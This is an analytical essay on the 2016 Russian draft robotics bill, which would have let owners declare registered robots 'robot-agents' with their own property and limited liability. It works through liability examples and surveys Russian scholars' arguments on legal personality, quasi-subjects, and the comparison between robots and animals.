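# Russian legal scholars on Vladislav Arkhipov's robot-law proposals

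## What the Grishin draft proposed

In December 2016 two St Petersburg lawyers, Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, wrote Russia's first bill on robotics. It would have added rules on robots to the Civil Code, which governs property, contracts and compensation for harm. The owner of a suitable robot could have declared it a "robot-agent", able to hold property, make contracts and owe debts in its own name, much as a company does. All other robots would have remained ordinary property. The bill never became law, but Russian legal scholars have continued to debate it, partly because its articles are specific enough to test on cases.

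The draft is usually called the "Grishin law" after Dmitry Grishin, who chaired the internet company Mail.ru Group and had founded the investment fund Grishin Robotics, according to EWDN's *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation*. The fund commissioned the text from Dentons, the international law firm where both authors practised. Naumov headed its Russian practice in intellectual property and information technology. Both men also taught law at St Petersburg State University, and Arkhipov, a legal theorist, has chaired a department there since 2019, according to *Vladislav Arkhipov*, a profile by his present firm, Denuo.

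Arkhipov and Naumov (2017) print the whole draft bill in *Искусственный интеллект и автономные устройства в контексте права* ("Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in the context of law") and call it a starting point for discussion, without claiming that legislators could use it as it stood. They had deliberately kept it simple by only amending the Civil Code, and meant to write a separate statute on robotics after the debate. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018) describe the bill's aim in the same way in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права?* ("Can a robot be a subject of law?"). Gadzhiev was then a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court.

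Press coverage was less careful. According to TheLawyerMag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*, the government aimed to enact the draft early the next year, which does not fit the authors' account. EWDN listed four situations in which making or altering a robot would be a crime, but the printed draft has no criminal provisions. The closest is a sentence in a new Article 138 that would have banned building into civilian robots any function knowingly designed to harm people or break the law.

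### The civil-law terms

Russian civil law separates subjects, who hold rights and duties, from objects, which those rights and duties concern. The subjects in Article 2 of *The Civil Code of the Russian Federation* (1994) are citizens, legal persons, and the state with its regions and municipalities. Objects include things, money, property rights and intellectual property. A delivery van is an object, and the firm that owns it is a subject. Without a special rule, a delivery robot is also an object.

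A legal person is an organisation that the law treats as a subject separate from its founders. Article 48 of the Russian Civil Code (*Гражданский кодекс Российской Федерации*, 2015) defines it as an organisation that has separate property, is liable for its obligations with that property, can acquire rights and bear duties in its own name, and can sue and be sued. Separate property matters most to creditors. It is kept apart from the founders' own money, and the company's creditors can usually collect only from it. By contrast, under Article 24 a citizen is liable for debts with everything he owns, except what procedural law protects from seizure.

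Under Article 1064, the ordinary rule for harm outside contracts, whoever caused the harm pays for it in full unless he proves that he was not at fault. Article 1079 sets a stricter rule for activities that put other people at increased risk, such as driving, building, or working with explosives or high-voltage electricity. The holder of a "source of increased danger" pays even without fault, unless he proves force majeure, that the victim intended the harm, or that somebody unlawfully took the source from him. Gross negligence by the victim reduces the sum.

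### From robot to robot-agent

Arkhipov and Naumov define a robot as a device that can act, determine its own actions and assess their consequences, using information from its surroundings and without full human control. Article 3 of the bill contains this definition as a stopgap, pending the separate statute. It also excludes programs that can do all of this but are not part of a distinct device meant to operate autonomously. The rules would therefore cover software inside a delivery cart but not similar software that trades shares from a data centre, however independent it was. This distinction looks somewhat arbitrary, and Arkhipov and Naumov themselves mention the view that the difference between robots and artificial agents in general will fade.

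Article 138 applies the general rules on property to robots unless a statute provides otherwise, a provision close to the Code's rule on animals. The new Chapter 5.1 (Articles 127.1 to 127.8) covers only robot-agents.

A robot becomes a robot-agent in two steps. First, the manufacturer voluntarily enters the model in a state register. Then the owner of a robot of that model publicly declares that it has begun to operate as a robot-agent, and from that moment the robot has legal capacity. Before then, its actions count as those of its holder, meaning whoever lawfully uses it as owner, tenant or on some other legal ground. If the model later drops out of the register, the owner is responsible to third parties for the robot's actions.

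A company comes into existence when it gets its own entry in a public register. The draft's robot register would have covered models rather than individual machines. A customer could have looked up the type of robot, but the draft provided no place to find out what a given robot-agent owned. It also set no minimum sum that the owner had to supply.

Otherwise the robot-agent closely resembles a company. Under Article 127.1 it has separate property, is liable for its obligations with that property, and can acquire rights and bear duties in its own name. This repeats Article 48 almost word for word, with a robot in place of the organisation. Only its ability to take part in civil proceedings is weaker, since it could do so only in cases laid down by statute, while a company can sue and be sued.

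Arkhipov and Naumov drew the parallel deliberately, paying particular attention to the fiction theory of the legal person, which holds that the legal order creates companies. If a legislature can make a legal subject out of a charter and a register entry, it can presumably make one out of a machine without first establishing that the machine has a will. Grishin put the point more loosely. According to Kremlyov and Vimyatnina in *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics*, he said that a robot, like a legal person, is a "special legal design". As historical background, Gadzhiev and Voinikanis write that Roman jurists used *persona* to mean a mask, a role in the legal world, rather than the human being who wore it.

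All this concerns what a legislature can do. Arkhipov and Naumov left to further debate whether it makes sense to use that power for robots. They also conceded that the legal personality of robots was probably not yet a pressing practical question.

### What a robot-agent could do, and who controls it

Article 127.6 would have let a robot-agent take part only in kinds of activity that the state body for robotics had approved, whereas a commercial company may generally engage in any activity that the law does not forbid. The state body could also have imposed further limits within each kind of activity. The Government would have acted as this body until the separate statute named another.

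The holder controls a robot-agent unless the owner and holder agree otherwise. Article 127.5 allows the rules on a company's highest governing body to apply to the controller by analogy, so far as the nature of robots permits. The controller exercises control by changing the parameters of the robot's software, database or information system, whereas shareholders do so by voting at a meeting. Altering the robot's functions or model does not count as control, and owners and holders may not alter the registered model. Anyone who does must suspend the robot until the register reflects the change. The draft contains no test for distinguishing a parameter from a function, which could be hard to do for a robot that adjusts its own behaviour.

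Article 127.4 of the draft would also have allowed a robot-agent to represent its owner or holder. In ordinary representation, under Article 182 of the Code, a deal that the representative makes binds the principal directly. For a robot-agent, the draft required a public declaration and a record in the robot's information system, signed with a qualifying electronic signature. The principal also had to let every contracting party see the scope of the authority beforehand. Without the declaration and the record, the robot-agent would have acted in its own name.

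Under Article 182, the setting alone can show that a person has authority, as with a cashier in a shop. The draft has no such rule for robots, so a customer who reasonably supposed that he was dealing with the owner's firm might find that his only debtor was the robot and that he could recover only from whatever property it had.

Article 127.7 requires robots to have an emergency function that lets the other party report a legal conflict the robot's system cannot resolve. Using it suspends the legal relationship until the robot's last owner or holder, whether a human being or a legal person, steps in. A person who uses the function without good reason pays for the resulting losses. In courts, police stations and other places that require a human presence, only the robot's owner may represent its interests. The draft does not extend this right to a holder who leases the robot, even though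 the lessee will often know more about the dispute.

Article 127.8, the last in the chapter, would allow industry bodies to write codes of conduct that bind owners, holders and robot-agents. The robot-agents could comply through a change in their software.

### Who pays: a worked example

Under Article 127.3, a robot-agent's owner and holder are generally liable for its actions only up to the value of the property they have handed over to it. But where liability stems from the robot's nature as property, especially as a source of increased danger, the holder is liable under Article 1079, without that limit. In both cases, the owner or holder can avoid liability by proving that the developer, manufacturer or service company created the grounds for it. That company is then liable regardless of fault.

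In a hypothetical case, a courier firm declares its delivery robot a robot-agent and gives it 300,000 roubles. The robot rents storage space in its own name and ends up owing a warehouse 500,000 roubles. The warehouse collects 300,000 and loses the remaining 200,000 because it cannot claim the firm's other assets, just as a company's creditor normally cannot claim the shareholders' assets.

If the robot was acting as the firm's authorised representative, however, the contract is the firm's own and the firm owes all 500,000. If the firm shows that the developer's actions led to the debt, the warehouse could try to recover the full 500,000 from the developer, because the limit in Article 127.3 refers only to owners and holders, although the wording does not settle the point.

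The robot's 300,000 roubles have already gone to the warehouse debt when it knocks down a pedestrian, whose injuries cost 700,000 roubles. If the robot counts as a source of increased danger, the firm, as its holder, pays the whole 700,000 from its own assets, whether or not it was at fault. The empty fund doesn't matter, because the draft's new paragraph 4 of Article 1079 treats the robot-agent as property for this purpose. If the firm had leased the robot to a shop, the shop would pay as holder.

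The firm keeps the usual defences, such as force majeure. Unlike the holder of a car under Article 1079, it can also avoid paying the 700,000 by proving that the manufacturer's actions caused the accident, in which case the manufacturer pays instead. The pedestrian could therefore face a longer dispute over whom to sue, but would not have to prove anybody's fault.

Much depends, then, on whether the robot is a source of increased danger. Under the new paragraph 4 it is one if its design or its information system makes harm more likely because humans cannot fully control it. But lack of full human control is already part of the definition of a robot, so the real test is the added likelihood of harm, and the draft sets no threshold. (The wider question is still open: Sukhanov (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте и гражданско-правовые проблемы цифровизации*, criticises a separate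 bill on AI for basing liability on fault and argues that the law should treat AI technologies as sources of increased danger.)

A light cart moving at walking pace might not meet the test, which would leave the pedestrian's position uncertain. Article 127.3 seems to cover all liability that stems from the robot's nature as property, whether or not the robot is dangerous, yet it refers every such case to Article 1079, which covers only dangerous activities. If a court applied the ordinary rule of Article 1064 instead, it could order the firm to pay 700,000 unless the firm disproved its fault. If it applied the general limit, the pedestrian could recover only from the robot's fund, which has nothing left.

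A stranger gap arises because the draft allows one robot-agent to be the holder of another. Paragraph 4 then makes the holder liable, without fault, for dangerous harm that the other robot-agent does. Suppose the courier firm had put another robot-agent, with 50,000 roubles of its own, in charge of the delivery robot. As written, the pedestrian's claim against the holder would be against that robot-agent and limited to its 50,000 roubles. It is hard to believe that the drafters wanted this result, since it would bring back limited liability in the one area where they had removed it.

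### Whose property is it?

The draft is inconsistent about who owns the 300,000 roubles. Under Article 127.1 the robot-agent has separate property of its own, but Article 127.3 measures the limit of liability by property that the owner or holder owns and has handed over for the robot to possess or use. If the firm still owns the money, the robot is only using the firm's property, while if the robot owns it, the firm has handed over nothing that it still owns and there is no property by which to measure the limit.

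The difference would matter once the robot earned money. Suppose it had collected 100,000 roubles in delivery fees before the warehouse debt fell due. The warehouse would recover 400,000 roubles if the fees are the robot's own property, but only 300,000 if the fund consists solely of what the firm handed over. The same doubt arises if the firm goes bankrupt, because its creditors could claim the robot's 300,000 roubles under only one reading. The draft also has no rule to stop the firm from taking the money back the day before payment is due, and none on whether the warehouse could seize the robot itself.

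Russian law offers a model that might reconcile the two articles. Under Article 48(3) of the *Гражданский кодекс Российской Федерации*, founders keep property rights over the assets of state and municipal unitary enterprises and of certain institutions, even though these bodies are legal persons. A robot-agent could hold its fund on similar terms, so that the fund would be separate for paying debts but would still belong to the owner. The draft uses the Code's terms for such holdings, "economic management" and "operational management", but only in Article 127.2, where they describe how a person may hold a robot. It does not specify the terms on which a robot holds its money.

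## Should a robot have any legal personality?

Russian scholars who oppose legal personality for robots mostly argue about robots or AI in general, and often picture a machine that holds rights for its own sake. The Grishin draft would have created a narrower status, under which a machine could own a fund and make contracts in its own name, within approved kinds of activity. An objection to the general idea can therefore be sound without applying to the draft.

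### Will, interests and guilt

*Transformation of Legal Personality* (Amelin, Channov and colleagues, 2022) reports that opponents of legal personality for robots rely mainly on the human qualities that a robot lacks. It quotes a 2019 thesis by the legal theorist Ponomareva, who argues that a subject of law must have a will and interests of its own and be able to take an attitude to its acts, which includes a sense of guilt. Ponomareva concludes that a robot, which has none of these, cannot be a subject of law or bear legal responsibility.

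Valery Zorkin, the chairman of the Constitutional Court, took a similar view at a legal forum in St Petersburg in 2024. He said that legal doctrine had always linked the concept of a person with will and interest. The Moscow lawyer Uvarkin (2026) quotes him with approval in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Personal autonomy and the autonomy of AI systems").

Channov (2022), a law professor in Saratov, argues that the answer depends on what "will" means. In *Робот (система искусственного интеллекта) как субъект (квазисубъект) права* ("The robot (AI system) as a subject (quasi-subject) of law"), he first sets aside most of the usual criteria for being a subject of law, such as the capacity to hold rights or to be liable, because a legislature can grant them to anything. It cannot grant a will, only establish whether one exists.

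Many writers treat will as an expression of self-awareness, so only a self-aware being can have goals that are really its own. Channov wrote in 2022 that no existing robot had a will in this sense, and that none could be a subject of law until somebody built a self-aware machine. Other writers define will as the ability to set a goal and overcome obstacles to reach it. Many existing systems can do this, using algorithms written by programmers or formed through the system's own learning. Channov thinks the law could admit a robot as a full subject under this second definition.

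The definition may be too broad. Uvarkin cites a view from the literature on AI under which even a thermostat counts as an agent, and a thermostat also pursues a goal against obstacles such as an open window. Channov partly answers this by treating will as necessary but not sufficient for legal personality, since Roman slaves plainly had wills and Roman law still classed them as things. On that view, the ability to pursue goals meets a condition for personality but gives no reason to grant it. Channov calls personality for robots possible but premature because he currently sees no advantage in it over a more limited status.

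Guilt matters less than Ponomareva supposes, at least for the draft. A robot-agent would have been liable mainly under its contracts, and Article 401(3) of the Civil Code, which Sukhanov cites, makes a business liable for breaking a contract even without fault. A courier company, for example, must pay its warehouse bill whether or not anyone there feels guilty. Anisimov (2026) notes in *Правосубъектность роботов* ("The legal personality of robots") that many countries even prosecute companies, which, like robots, feel no guilt.

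Amelin and colleagues propose that when a court does have to establish fault, it should examine the robot's goal, why the robot adopted it, how the action should have achieved it, and why the result differed. They concede that this fails for deep neural networks whose workings nobody can trace. In those cases, the law would have to presume that the robot intended whatever it did.

According to Amelin and colleagues, Arkhipov and Naumov counted emotions among the indispensable signs of a subject of law in a 2017 article on will and legal personality in the law journal *Zakon*. They used "emotions" in a narrow sense, to mean the ability to experience rights and duties as bound up with each other. A debtor with this ability would feel the debt as something the creditor is entitled to. The wording recalls Leon Petrażycki, who taught in St Petersburg before the revolution and explained law through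 emotions of this kind.

According to Amelin and colleagues, the same article also compares robots and people from the outside. Viewed this way, an algorithm that lets a robot set its own goals works the same way as a person forming a legal will. A warehouse operator, for example, needs to know only that the robot orders storage and pays for it. This view is hard to reconcile with the emotional condition, which concerns what happens inside the machine.

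The draft did not require a robot-agent to meet that condition; a registered model and the owner's declaration were enough. Perhaps the authors meant full legal personality when they wrote about emotions, and saw the robot-agent as a technical device that didn't need them. If so, their condition and Ponomareva's objection both concern a far more advanced machine than the robot-agent in the draft.

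Uvarkin defends a stricter version of the objection. He argues that a subject of law is autonomous in Kant's sense, with a will that sets its own law, whereas an autonomous machine merely works for some time without outside control. His example is two Facebook chatbots that, by his account, invented their own language in 2017 while negotiating with each other. They chose their tactics, but the developers had set the task, and in his view the chatbots would have shown autonomy by refusing it. This test is doubtful because developers now train chatbots to refuse some requests, and such a refusal does not prove an independent will. A human employee who carries out an assigned task may also still have an independent will.

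Lawyers who make this argument also commit themselves to a view about human free will. Uvarkin mentions the neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky, who considers free choice an illusion, and answers only briefly that biology cannot explain creative impulses or self-sacrifice. Amelin and colleagues avoid the dispute by arguing that if the actions of some parties to legal relations turned out to be more determined than lawyers assume, everybody else's legal position would stay much the same.

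Anisimov points out that a robot has no good of its own for the law to protect. The interests at stake all belong to developers, users or the public, as they do with a food processor. This is a good argument against giving robots rights for their own benefit, but the draft's robot-agent existed for the convenience of its owner and the people who dealt with it, much as a company does.

### The people behind a company

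Arkhipov and Naumov modelled the robot-agent on the company, so a difference between the two could undermine their whole design. Their critics argue that a company can be a subject of law because the people behind it supply its will. Nobody does this for a robot, they say, so the law cannot treat robots as it treats companies.

Channov draws this conclusion from what he calls the human-centred approach, which holds that every subject of law is a human being or a community of human beings. A robot could become a subject of law only as a new kind, an "electronic person". Uvarkin relies on Article 53 of the Civil Code, under which a company acts through its governing bodies. However complicated those bodies are, the will they form always comes from human beings.

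Uvarkin also answers the *Zakon* article, in which Arkhipov and Naumov noted, as a new legal problem, that a company is an intellectual construction while a robot is a program built into a thing. Uvarkin considers this difference fundamental. People use companies to take part in economic life, whereas the electronic agent, he writes, serves the idea that humans and AI are equal. That idea is hard to find in the draft, which kept the robot-agent under a human or corporate controller and treated it as property when it injured somebody.

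Sergey Arkhipov (2023), a legal theorist in Yekaterinburg who shares a surname with the draft's co-author, lists Vladislav Arkhipov and Naumov among the writers who want to recognise more kinds of legal subject. In *Субъект права в цифровую эпоху* ("The subject of law in the digital age") he takes up the jurist Pokrovsky's idea that people create a company by passing on part of their own legal selves. A lawyer who founds a firm gives it skills, reputation and clients as well as property. Sergey Arkhipov therefore rejects the theory that companies are fictions, to which Vladislav Arkhipov and Naumov had given particular attention. If a fiction is enough, he writes, a child's doll, the wind or a wood goblin could take the robot's place. He adds that a fictional state could have no sovereignty or separation of powers.

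The draft partly meets this objection, because every robot-agent has an owner and a controller. In Pokrovsky's terms, one could say that the courier firm passes part of its business to the delivery robot. Still, a company's director can consider a particular contract before signing it, while the robot's controller may learn of the storage contract only when the bill arrives. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because a company that orders its stock by software is in the same position, and few people would doubt that it has made the contract.

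The law has also recognised subjects that have no members. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis mention an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, ships in the maritime law of some countries, and Hindu idols, which Indian courts recognise as legal persons able to sue. Human beings act for all of these, as when an idol's caretaker speaks for it in court. A robot that made its own contracts would be new because it would act without a human representative.

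### Property and the shifting of liability

Sukhanov, a civil lawyer at Moscow State University, thinks legal personality depends on having property, not on having a will. Each participant in civil dealings needs its own property to answer for its debts. A company has such property and AI has none, so he considers legal personality for AI impossible in principle. He also suspects that attempts to recognise it come from developers and users who want to pass on their own liability.

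The draft would have let an owner provide a robot with property, just as somebody has to provide a company with property, so "impossible in principle" is too strong. A weaker version of the objection still holds. The draft set no minimum fund, so a robot-agent with ten roubles would have satisfied its terms, and creditors had no way to look up what a robot owned. Amelin and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which a robot could not start work without a fund calculated from its physical characteristics and field of use, and would need a new payment into the fund after each payout.

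Sukhanov's suspicion is justified for one kind of debt. In the courier example, the warehouse lost 200,000 roubles that it could have collected if the firm had made the contract itself. However, the owner gained from this, not the developer, and the draft could have made the developer liable regardless of fault.

Sukhanov and the draft nearly agree on physical harm. He treats AI as a source of increased danger, relying on a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that applies this label to activities more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control them. The draft's addition to Article 1079 uses almost the same test and leaves the holder liable without limit.

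One reason to protect the pedestrian better than the warehouse is that the warehouse chose to deal with the robot and could have asked the firm for a guarantee. But if a court decided that the cart was not dangerous, Sukhanov's suspicion could be right for injuries too.

Uvarkin raises a more serious objection to the draft, which is that electronic agents are unnecessary. He sees no use for one except to make it pay for damage, which would require property separate from its developer's or operator's. Companies already exist to separate property, and nobody has shown that they do this badly for AI.

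The courier firm could set up a subsidiary, give it the robot and 300,000 roubles, and let it rent the storage space. The warehouse would be at least as well off as under the draft, and could also claim against the robot itself as the subsidiary's property. The pedestrian would probably be worse off, because the subsidiary would be the robot's holder and the pedestrian normally could not claim against the parent firm's assets.

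This is a problem for another of Uvarkin's claims, that an electronic agent would merely free the real wrongdoers from liability. Where the robot counts as dangerous, the draft would have freed them from less liability than the company form he prefers. The draft mostly offered owners convenience, since the owner of a thousand robots could have declared each one without founding a thousand companies. But some of the paperwork this saves, such as a separate register entry for every company, protects the people who deal with those companies.

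Anisimov fears that a robot without assets would become a "digital scapegoat". He also presents the opposing argument that if a robot had an insurance fund, the victim could sue the robot alone instead of searching for the responsible party among developers, owners and users. He prefers compulsory insurance and a presumption that the manufacturer is at fault, on the principle that whoever profits from a technology should carry its risks. Insurance could give the victim the same advantage without creating a new subject of law, if the victim could claim directly from the insurer.

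### The mask and the balance of costs

The main defence of robot personality, by Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, treats it as a practical question. They start from the Roman *persona*, or mask, and cite the historian Wu, who found that Roman jurists wrote of wearing or bearing a *persona* and never of being one. In this account, European lawyers did not equate the mask with its wearer until the nineteenth century, largely because of Savigny's fiction theory, which assumed that only living people could be real subjects. In practice the mask and fiction theories lead to much the same result, since both leave a legislature equally free to grant legal personality.

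Sergey Arkhipov also separates the legal person from the human body, but he finds human qualities behind the mask, such as values and a sense of what is lawful. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis treat legal personality as a role that the law can assign wherever it is useful. Roman usage cannot settle this disagreement, because it helps explain how the law could give a robot a role but not why it should.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis draw on American pragmatism for their reasoning. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that lawyers should define a corporation's personality by its effects rather than look for its inner essence. The judge Richard Posner later proposed deciding whether animals should have legal personality by weighing the costs and benefits, and Gadzhiev and Voinikanis apply his method to robots.

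Their example is a self-learning drone that injures its owner or someone else. If the software was defective, the manufacturer is responsible, and if the owner trained the drone badly, the owner is. But nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, and it may be very hard to trace the injury to either party. If the drone were a subject of law, with money from insurance or another source, the victim could recover damages from it. They add that if a robot could not pay, giving it legal personality would be hard to justify.

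Russian law already deals with part of this case, because a bystander injured by a source of increased danger does not have to trace the cause. An injured owner has a harder time, because he is usually the holder of that source himself.

The example also fits the draft poorly. The draft left the holder liable for injuries of this kind and limited the owner's liability mainly for contracts, which Gadzhiev and Voinikanis hardly discuss. Their summary of the draft omits the limit. They also do not weigh the alternatives as they recommend. They name compulsory insurance and an employer's liability for his agent, but do not compare the drawbacks of these with those of creating a new legal subject.

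They are more persuasive on human dignity. A 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee warned that electronic personality would blur the boundary between people and machines. Anisimov reports that hundreds of scientists, engineers and lawyers signed an open letter with a similar warning. He also asks what would stop a robot from claiming a right not to be switched off, since courts already grant companies some constitutional rights.

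Gadzhiev and Voinikanis reply that a robot can be a subject of law only for a particular purpose and in particular relations. The draft is consistent with this view, since it gave the robot-agent a role in approved dealings but no general list of rights. Channov notes that legal doctrine gives companies no list of inalienable rights. He also doubts that a machine would stop obeying people just because someone had entered the information that it was now a subject of law.

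Gadzhiev and Voinikanis are less reliable on the draft itself. They take the robot-agent for a fairly simple contracting program of a kind businesses had used for decades. They reason that because its only purpose was to make deals, the drafters cannot have meant self-learning machines that act independently in the physical world. They compare the robot-agent to the "electronic agents" that parties may use to make contracts under a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications.

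The draft's definition does not support this reading, since it covered only devices that act without full human control, not programs without a device. The legal effect also differs, because the official commentary on the convention attributes a computer's operations to the person on whose behalf it works, whereas a robot-agent without recorded authority would have owed the debt itself. They are right, though, that the draft did not require a robot-agent to learn.

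Anisimov also understates the proposal. He writes that Russian initiatives on robot law never aimed at full legal personality but sought to clarify the robot's position as an object. The Grishin draft did not aim at full personality, but it did give the robot-agent legal capacity, which no object has. Anisimov sees no grounds for robot personality now, though he might accept a limited status in future for robots that trade or manage an insurance fund under human supervision. That status looks much like the robot-agent's.

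Gadzhiev and Voinikanis also leave recognition to the future. They write that robots might become a special kind of legal person, a category that already includes Cossack societies and peasant farms, if more advanced AI creates a need for it.

Vladislav Arkhipov has since supervised a much more sceptical thesis at St Petersburg State University, Fedoruk's *Институт юридической ответственности в контексте развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal liability in the context of the development of AI technologies", 2024). She asks whether the law needs new "quasi-" and "pseudo-" constructions at all, or whether existing liability rules already cover harm done with AI. She recalls that lawyers in the 1990s expected the internet to change how national law applies, and that the changes turned out smaller than they had thought. Arkhipov may not share his student's views, so the thesis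 does not establish that he gave up the robot-agent, but it is compatible with the doubts he and Naumov had already expressed in 2017 about how pressing the question was.

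## Robots as property, like animals, or as quasi-subjects

Article 138 of the Grishin draft left ordinary robots as property. It closely follows the wording of Article 137 of the Civil Code, which covers animals, and would have come directly after it. The draft never mentions animals, and Arkhipov and Naumov do not argue for the comparison in the paper that contains it, so the analogy rests on the similar wording.

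### Articles 137 and 138

Under Article 137, the general rules on property apply to animals unless a statute or other legal act provides otherwise, and people exercising their rights may not treat animals cruelly, contrary to the principles of humanity.

Article 138 begins by leaving the definition of a robot to future legislation on robotics, while the article on animals has no similar provision. It then repeats that article's property rule almost word for word, but also allows for exceptions in the Code itself. This addition was needed because the biggest exception, the chapter on robot-agents, would have been part of the Code.

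In place of the ban on cruelty to animals, Article 138 bans knowingly harmful or unlawful functions in civilian robots. This ban binds anyone who makes, services or operates a robot, and it protects people from the robot, whereas the cruelty ban protects the animal from its owner. An owner who needlessly destroyed his own robot would violate neither article.

The property rule would have changed little by itself. Golovina (2023), a legal theorist in Moscow, argues in *Квазисубъекты права в современной теории правоотношений* ("Quasi-subjects of law in the modern theory of legal relations") that robots are already things under the Code. An owner can sell a robot, give it away or leave it to heirs. Creditors can claim it if the owner goes bankrupt, and a divorce court can award it to the owner's spouse. A consumer who buys one has the usual right to a safe product.

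Filipova and Koroteev (2023) agree in *Будущее искусственного интеллекта: объект или субъект права?* ("The future of artificial intelligence: object or subject of law?"). They compare a robot to an indivisible thing, since removing the software from the body changes the robot's purpose or destroys it. They also see sense in a proposal they attribute to Arkhipov and Naumov, to regulate advanced systems in detail as a special kind of property "able to act autonomously", a description that would fit animals such as dogs equally well.

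### A dog and a delivery robot

In Golovina's view, robots differ from other things because they have a degree of autonomy, as animals do. Her examples are a fighting dog that attacks someone and a security robot weighing about 136 kilograms that knocked down a small boy in a Californian shopping centre and drove over him. Presumably nobody ordered either attack. The analogy shows how the law can deal with such cases by holding the keeper responsible, without having to establish whether the dog or the robot was to blame.

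Suppose a dog bites one passer-by and an ordinary delivery robot, not declared a robot-agent, runs into another. The dog's owner pays under the ordinary rule unless he proves he was not at fault, for example because a burglar let the dog out of a locked yard. Article 1079, on sources of increased danger, does not name animals, but its list is open, so the victim of a fighting dog could argue that the owner should pay even without fault.

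The robot's holder faces the same two possibilities. The draft's test of increased danger would have given the court some help here. If the robot met that test, the holder would pay the 200,000 roubles regardless of fault.

If the robot did not meet the test, the analogy would become misleading. Controlling a dog is the owner's job, so he can rarely show that he did everything right. A courier firm might easily show that it had serviced the robot, installed every update and kept to the permitted route, and that the robot swerved because of software the firm could neither read nor change. The passer-by would then have to seek compensation from someone else.

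Golovina lists who might be liable when a robot causes harm: the manufacturer if the construction was defective, the programmer if the program was defective, the owner, or a user who operated the robot wrongly and who may also be the victim. A dog has no manufacturer or programmer, though a breeder influences its temperament. One dog's bad habit also cannot appear overnight in a thousand others, as a software fault can in robots.

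The draft addressed manufacturers in its chapter on robot-agents. For ordinary robots, it had only a ban on knowingly harmful functions, and that ban would not cover an honest programming mistake.

Another difference from animals is that even an ordinary robot might make a contract, for example by ordering its own spare parts. Article 127.1 of the draft treats the actions of a robot that is not yet a robot-agent as its holder's, "in accordance with the general rules on robots". But Article 138, where one would look for those rules, has none on this point, and another paragraph of Article 127.1 excludes unregistered models from the whole chapter. A court would probably still hold a firm to an order its robot placed through the firm's account, but the law on animals would not help the court reach that result.

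The most obvious difference between animals and robots is that animals can suffer. Golovina notes that an owner may break his table but faces punishment for cruelty to his dog, although both are his property. Filipova and Koroteev report that some advocates of rights for AI appeal to its potential "suffering", and that people can become attached to robots as they do to pets. They consider such grounds largely theoretical and subjective. The drafters were right to depart from Article 137 on this point, since a ban on cruelty to delivery robots would protect nobody.

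There is little direct discussion of the draft's analogy between robots and animals. Golovina and Channov both liken robots to animals, but neither applies the comparison to Article 138. Channov thinks a robot is closer to an animal than to a company, because any will it had would be its own rather than that of the people behind it. He is discussing robots as possible subjects of law, and he sees a difficulty. If animals became subjects with inalienable rights, states would have to secure those rights, and robots recognised as subjects could likewise "claim" protection from cruel treatment. The draft, by contrast, used the resemblance to keep most robots as objects.

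Gadzhiev and Voinikanis explicitly decline to treat robots as thinking or feeling beings. They use animals to show that legal personality is not directly linked to human qualities. In 1998 Canada's justice ministry asked the public whether criminal law should continue to treat cruelty to animals as an offence against property. After a long dispute the property view prevailed, and at least eight later bills failed. New Zealand, by contrast, amended its animal welfare law in 2015 to recognise that animals have feelings. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis conclude that recognising legal personality can sometimes work better than other legal solutions.

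These examples support the argument only weakly. The New Zealand amendment recognised that animals have feelings, which humans share and robots lack, but it did not grant animals legal personality. A ban on cruelty also places duties on people without making the animal a legal subject. The legal theorist Rybin mentions a better example, a New Zealand river that became a legal person in 2017 although it has no human qualities.

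### What a quasi-subject lacks

Some scholars look for a status between object and subject. Russian lawyers already called nations, families and workforces "quasi-subjects", meaning that they have some but not all features of a subject of law. Iriskina and Belyakov applied the term to robots in a 2016 article on liability for harm that a robot causes "as a quasi-subject of civil-law relations". Arkhipov and Naumov cite the article as a sign that Russian writers had begun to ask about a robot's own liability. Golovina draws on it for an American proposal to recognise the AI in Google's self-driving cars as the driver. This would give the AI a partial legal status, since a driver has duties on the road but need not own anything.

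Gadzhiev and Voinikanis offer the quasi-subject as an alternative to making robots a special kind of legal person. The law could treat robots "as if" they were subjects, using the technique of Article 124 of the Code, which applies the rules on legal persons to the state and its regions. The robot-agent comes close to this, because the draft applied the rules on a company's highest governing body to the robot's controller by analogy. Article 124 is a slightly awkward precedent, though, because the state is a full subject of civil law. The Code applies the rules on legal persons to it for convenience, which does not show how something can be less than a subject.

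Channov gives the fullest case for stopping at this middle status. In his view, a quasi-subject is always distinguished by its lack of a will, but a legislature can still give it a registration number, assets, powers and liability. The law can therefore use all of these without settling the dispute over will. The status also avoids the question of inalienable rights, such as the rights to function, to a power supply and to self-learning that other writers have proposed. Channov invokes Occam's razor to argue that the law should not add a new kind of subject before it needs one.

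Channov disagrees with Ponomareva, who holds that quasi-subjects generally have rights but no duties. He says this may suit a nation or a family, because the point of recognising them is to protect them. Robots, in his view, need duties and liability, while rights are optional. A robot-agent that owes a warehouse 500,000 roubles has a duty, so it would not fit Ponomareva's general rule, even though she counts robots among the quasi-subjects.

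The robot in the draft would easily meet Channov's definition of a quasi-subject, though the definition may be too broad. For him, a quasi-subject may lack any of the essential features of a subject, depending on the case, so a robot would qualify with or without a fund and full liability. His argument shows that lawyers can do without the word "subject", but not which of the draft's rules they should keep.

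Golovina defines the quasi-subject in almost the opposite way to Channov, who holds that it can never have a will of its own. She defines it as an object of law that has autonomy of will and can make decisions with legal consequences that its owner's will does not cover. She counts animals as quasi-subjects and expects robots to join them in future. The two scholars may mean different things by "will", since Golovina also writes that today's robots have no trace of consciousness.

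Under her definition, the owner's declaration would be irrelevant. A robot-agent that chose its own warehouse might qualify, but one that renewed the same contract every month on fixed instructions would not, although the draft gave both the same legal capacity. The dog could also qualify, and so could an ordinary, unregistered delivery robot that chose its own route and hit a pedestrian.

Chubukova (2023) argues in *Квазисубъекты в киберправе* ("Quasi-subjects in cyber law") that robots and AI systems can have rights and duties but cannot be held liable, for much the same reasons that Ponomareva gives against their personality. The robot-agent does not fit this description, because it would have been liable for its debts with its own property. Chubukova describes that provision, yet writes that all researchers accept that electronic persons cannot have every feature of a subject, and names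 liability as the missing feature.

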